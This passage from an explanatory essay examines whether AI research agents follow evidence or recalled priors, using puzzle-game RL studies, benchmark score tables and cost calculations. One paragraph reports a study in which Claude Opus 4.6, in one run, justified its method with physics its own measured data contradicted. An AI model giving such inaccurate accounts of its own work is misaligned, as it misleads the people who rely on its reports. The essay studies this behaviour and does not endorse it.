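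This also explains why large groups did worse. With 256 attempts per problem, the budget covered only 400 problems. When 5% of chests had changed, the hammer could succeed in only about 20 of those groups, and 1 run in 10 learned to switch. When the model went through the same 400 problems eight times, all 10 runs learned to switch.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found that RL could extend a skill to a new context only if earlier training had included a little of that context, and 1% of the training data was enough. The puzzle results suggest that the minimum depends on how much RL the model gets. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions.

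An agent's persistence with batch normalization could have a similar origin. If the layer helped in nearly all of its practice tasks, the agent may seldom have earned a reward by dropping it. It might then keep using the layer out of habit, even while correctly reporting that it does harm. This is speculative, since the puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters and used a language of 108 words.

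#### Well-learned rules didn't resist evidence more

In the study, each failure changed the model's choice less when a rule had appeared in only 900 games than when it had appeared in far more. This was unexpected, because one would expect a model to persist most with the rules it knows best. Perhaps the model learned from the extra games both that the key usually works and what to do when it doesn't.

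A larger model gave the opposite result. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary training, on single decisions from the game. It switched after one failure 95% of the time when it had a weak prior in the rule and 74% of the time when it had a strong one. Part of this difference was there before any failure. The model couldn't play whole games reliably, so the researchers didn't try RL on it.

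Designers can't infer the strength of an agent's prior from how long it persists with a technique. A model trained on a lot of text about batch normalization was probably also trained on accounts of people removing it, and might give it up readily.

### What it means for ordinary scores

Altered tasks are supposed to reveal something about an agent's success on ordinary ones. Imagine three agents with these success rates:

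| Agent | Standard version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary benchmark contains only standard tasks, so it would rank A and B equal and C far behind. The altered version shows that B's success depends heavily on the familiar technique working, and A's hardly depends on it. C shows no such dependence, but it may be bad at writing code and fail half of all tasks, standard or altered.

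B succeeded in 90% of its runs on the standard version. If in every run B either follows the evidence or uses the technique regardless, and the two versions are equally hard, then recall accounts for 60 of every 90 successes and evidence for the other 30.

Both assumptions are doubtful. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses similar reasoning to detect memorised test questions. It compares each question with a paraphrase, assuming that a model with the necessary skill will do equally well on both. That is reasonable because a paraphrase keeps the same answer, but an altered research task has a different answer, which may be harder to find. If a search method with no knowledge of the literature succeeded only two-thirds as often on the altered version, B's 30 successes there would correspond to 45 on the standard version. Recall would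 then explain 45 of the 90 successes, not 60.

A single run can also rely on both memory and evidence. Suppose B starts out 95% confident in batch normalization and gives each result only a fifth of its proper weight. It would need four results of −1 to reject batch normalization, so with a budget of three comparisons it fails the altered task. Its results still affect its choices, since one bad result would be enough for it to reject a technique it had no initial leaning towards or against. On the standard version, its memory and its results both favoured batch normalization, and either would have been sufficient. B's failure shows that three results couldn't outweigh its memory, but it doesn't show that results played no part in its earlier success.

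A's high score on the altered version doesn't rule out recall either. A might have remembered a known exception, or that group normalization is the usual replacement. It might also investigate only when a recalled technique fails. On the standard version, it would add batch normalization, see the score rise and write the textbook explanation without testing it. On the altered version, the score would fall and A would investigate. A would do well on both versions, even though the diagnosis in its report on the standard version came from memory.

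*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) describes an agent that corrected one false belief and then defended another. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reached a simulated detector. In five runs, the instructions included a false claim that a larger share of the electrons' light arrives early. The agent's own data showed the reverse, and it rejected the claim all five times. But in one of those runs, it chose a different measure and justified it with physics that its own tables contradicted. It claimed that geometry alone spread the muons' light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although it had measured a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds at the shortest distance.

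B's 90% is still a fair measure of how often it solves tasks like those in the benchmark, but it is weak evidence of how B would do where the literature is wrong.

### Is persistence just good practice?

Someone choosing between the agents might not care about the difference. If familiar techniques fail in 5% of real tasks, A would succeed in 89.8% of all real tasks and B in 87.0%. B would do worse than C only if the techniques failed in more than two-thirds of tasks. Researchers rely on past results because those results are usually right, and it would be odd to criticise an agent for doing the same. Even Chauhan, whose benchmark is meant to catch agents that cling to familiar laws, regards priors as useful rather than a defect.

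The cost of persistence can be calculated. Take 1,000 tasks in which a familiar technique adds 1 point of accuracy in 950 and costs 1 point in 50. As before, each comparison trains one network with the technique and one without, and identical runs vary by half a point. The table shows the total gain from different ways of deciding whether to keep the technique:

| Approach | Drops it where it helps (950 tasks) | Drops it where it harms (50 tasks) | Total gain in points |
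|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep it | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Drop it if one comparison goes against it | 75 | 46 | 871 |
| Weigh one comparison against the prior | 7 | 32 | 926 |
| Weigh two comparisons against the prior | 3 | 45 | 942 |
| Give two comparisons a third of their proper weight | 0 | 21 | 921 |
| Know the truth in advance | 0 | 50 | 950 |

The objection is strong here. An agent that never drops the technique loses only 50 of a possible 950 points and does better than one that reacts to every bad result. Weighing two comparisons recovers 42 of those 50 points but takes 2,000 comparisons in total.

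Always keeping the technique does worse under other assumptions. If the technique lowers the score by 10 points in each of the 50 bad tasks, always keeping it loses 500 points on those tasks instead of 50. The failure rate may also be higher for research agents, since people may turn to them after standard methods have given poor results. At a failure rate of 30%, always keeping the technique gains a net 400 points out of a possible 700.

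Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a research agent finds what it is supposed to find. An agent that always concludes that the technique helps will be wrong about all 50 exceptions, which may be the most interesting results in the set.

The usual reply to the objection is that the agent can reasonably start with a prior but is wrong not to update it. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the Bayesian view behind this, in which later work starts from the updated beliefs. The 5% failure rate is the right number before the first experiment. Two comparisons would outweigh the prior in about 48 of the 1,000 tasks, and the technique would be harmful in about 45 of those. An agent with such results should no longer rely on the technique's general success rate, because the chance of harm is now 94%.

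The reply works well against an agent that already has clear results, because following them takes no extra computing time. But if a technique fails in only one task in 1,000, two results of −1 still leave a 25% chance that it helps, so a third comparison is sensible. Extra trials are therefore easiest to defend for the techniques best suited to altered tasks.

The reply also applies to agents that give up too soon. A test that penalised only persistence would favour the agent that drops the technique after any bad comparison, which catches 46 of the 50 harmful cases. That agent still has the lowest total in the table. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents that run into faults in their environment, identifies the point at which an agent has enough evidence and records both mistakes, continuing to try after that point and giving up before it.

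On these assumptions, using batch normalization a fifth time is a mistake if the code is verified and every comparison has shown a one-point loss. Whether the third and fourth attempts are also mistakes depends on how often the technique fails in real research, which nobody seems to have measured.
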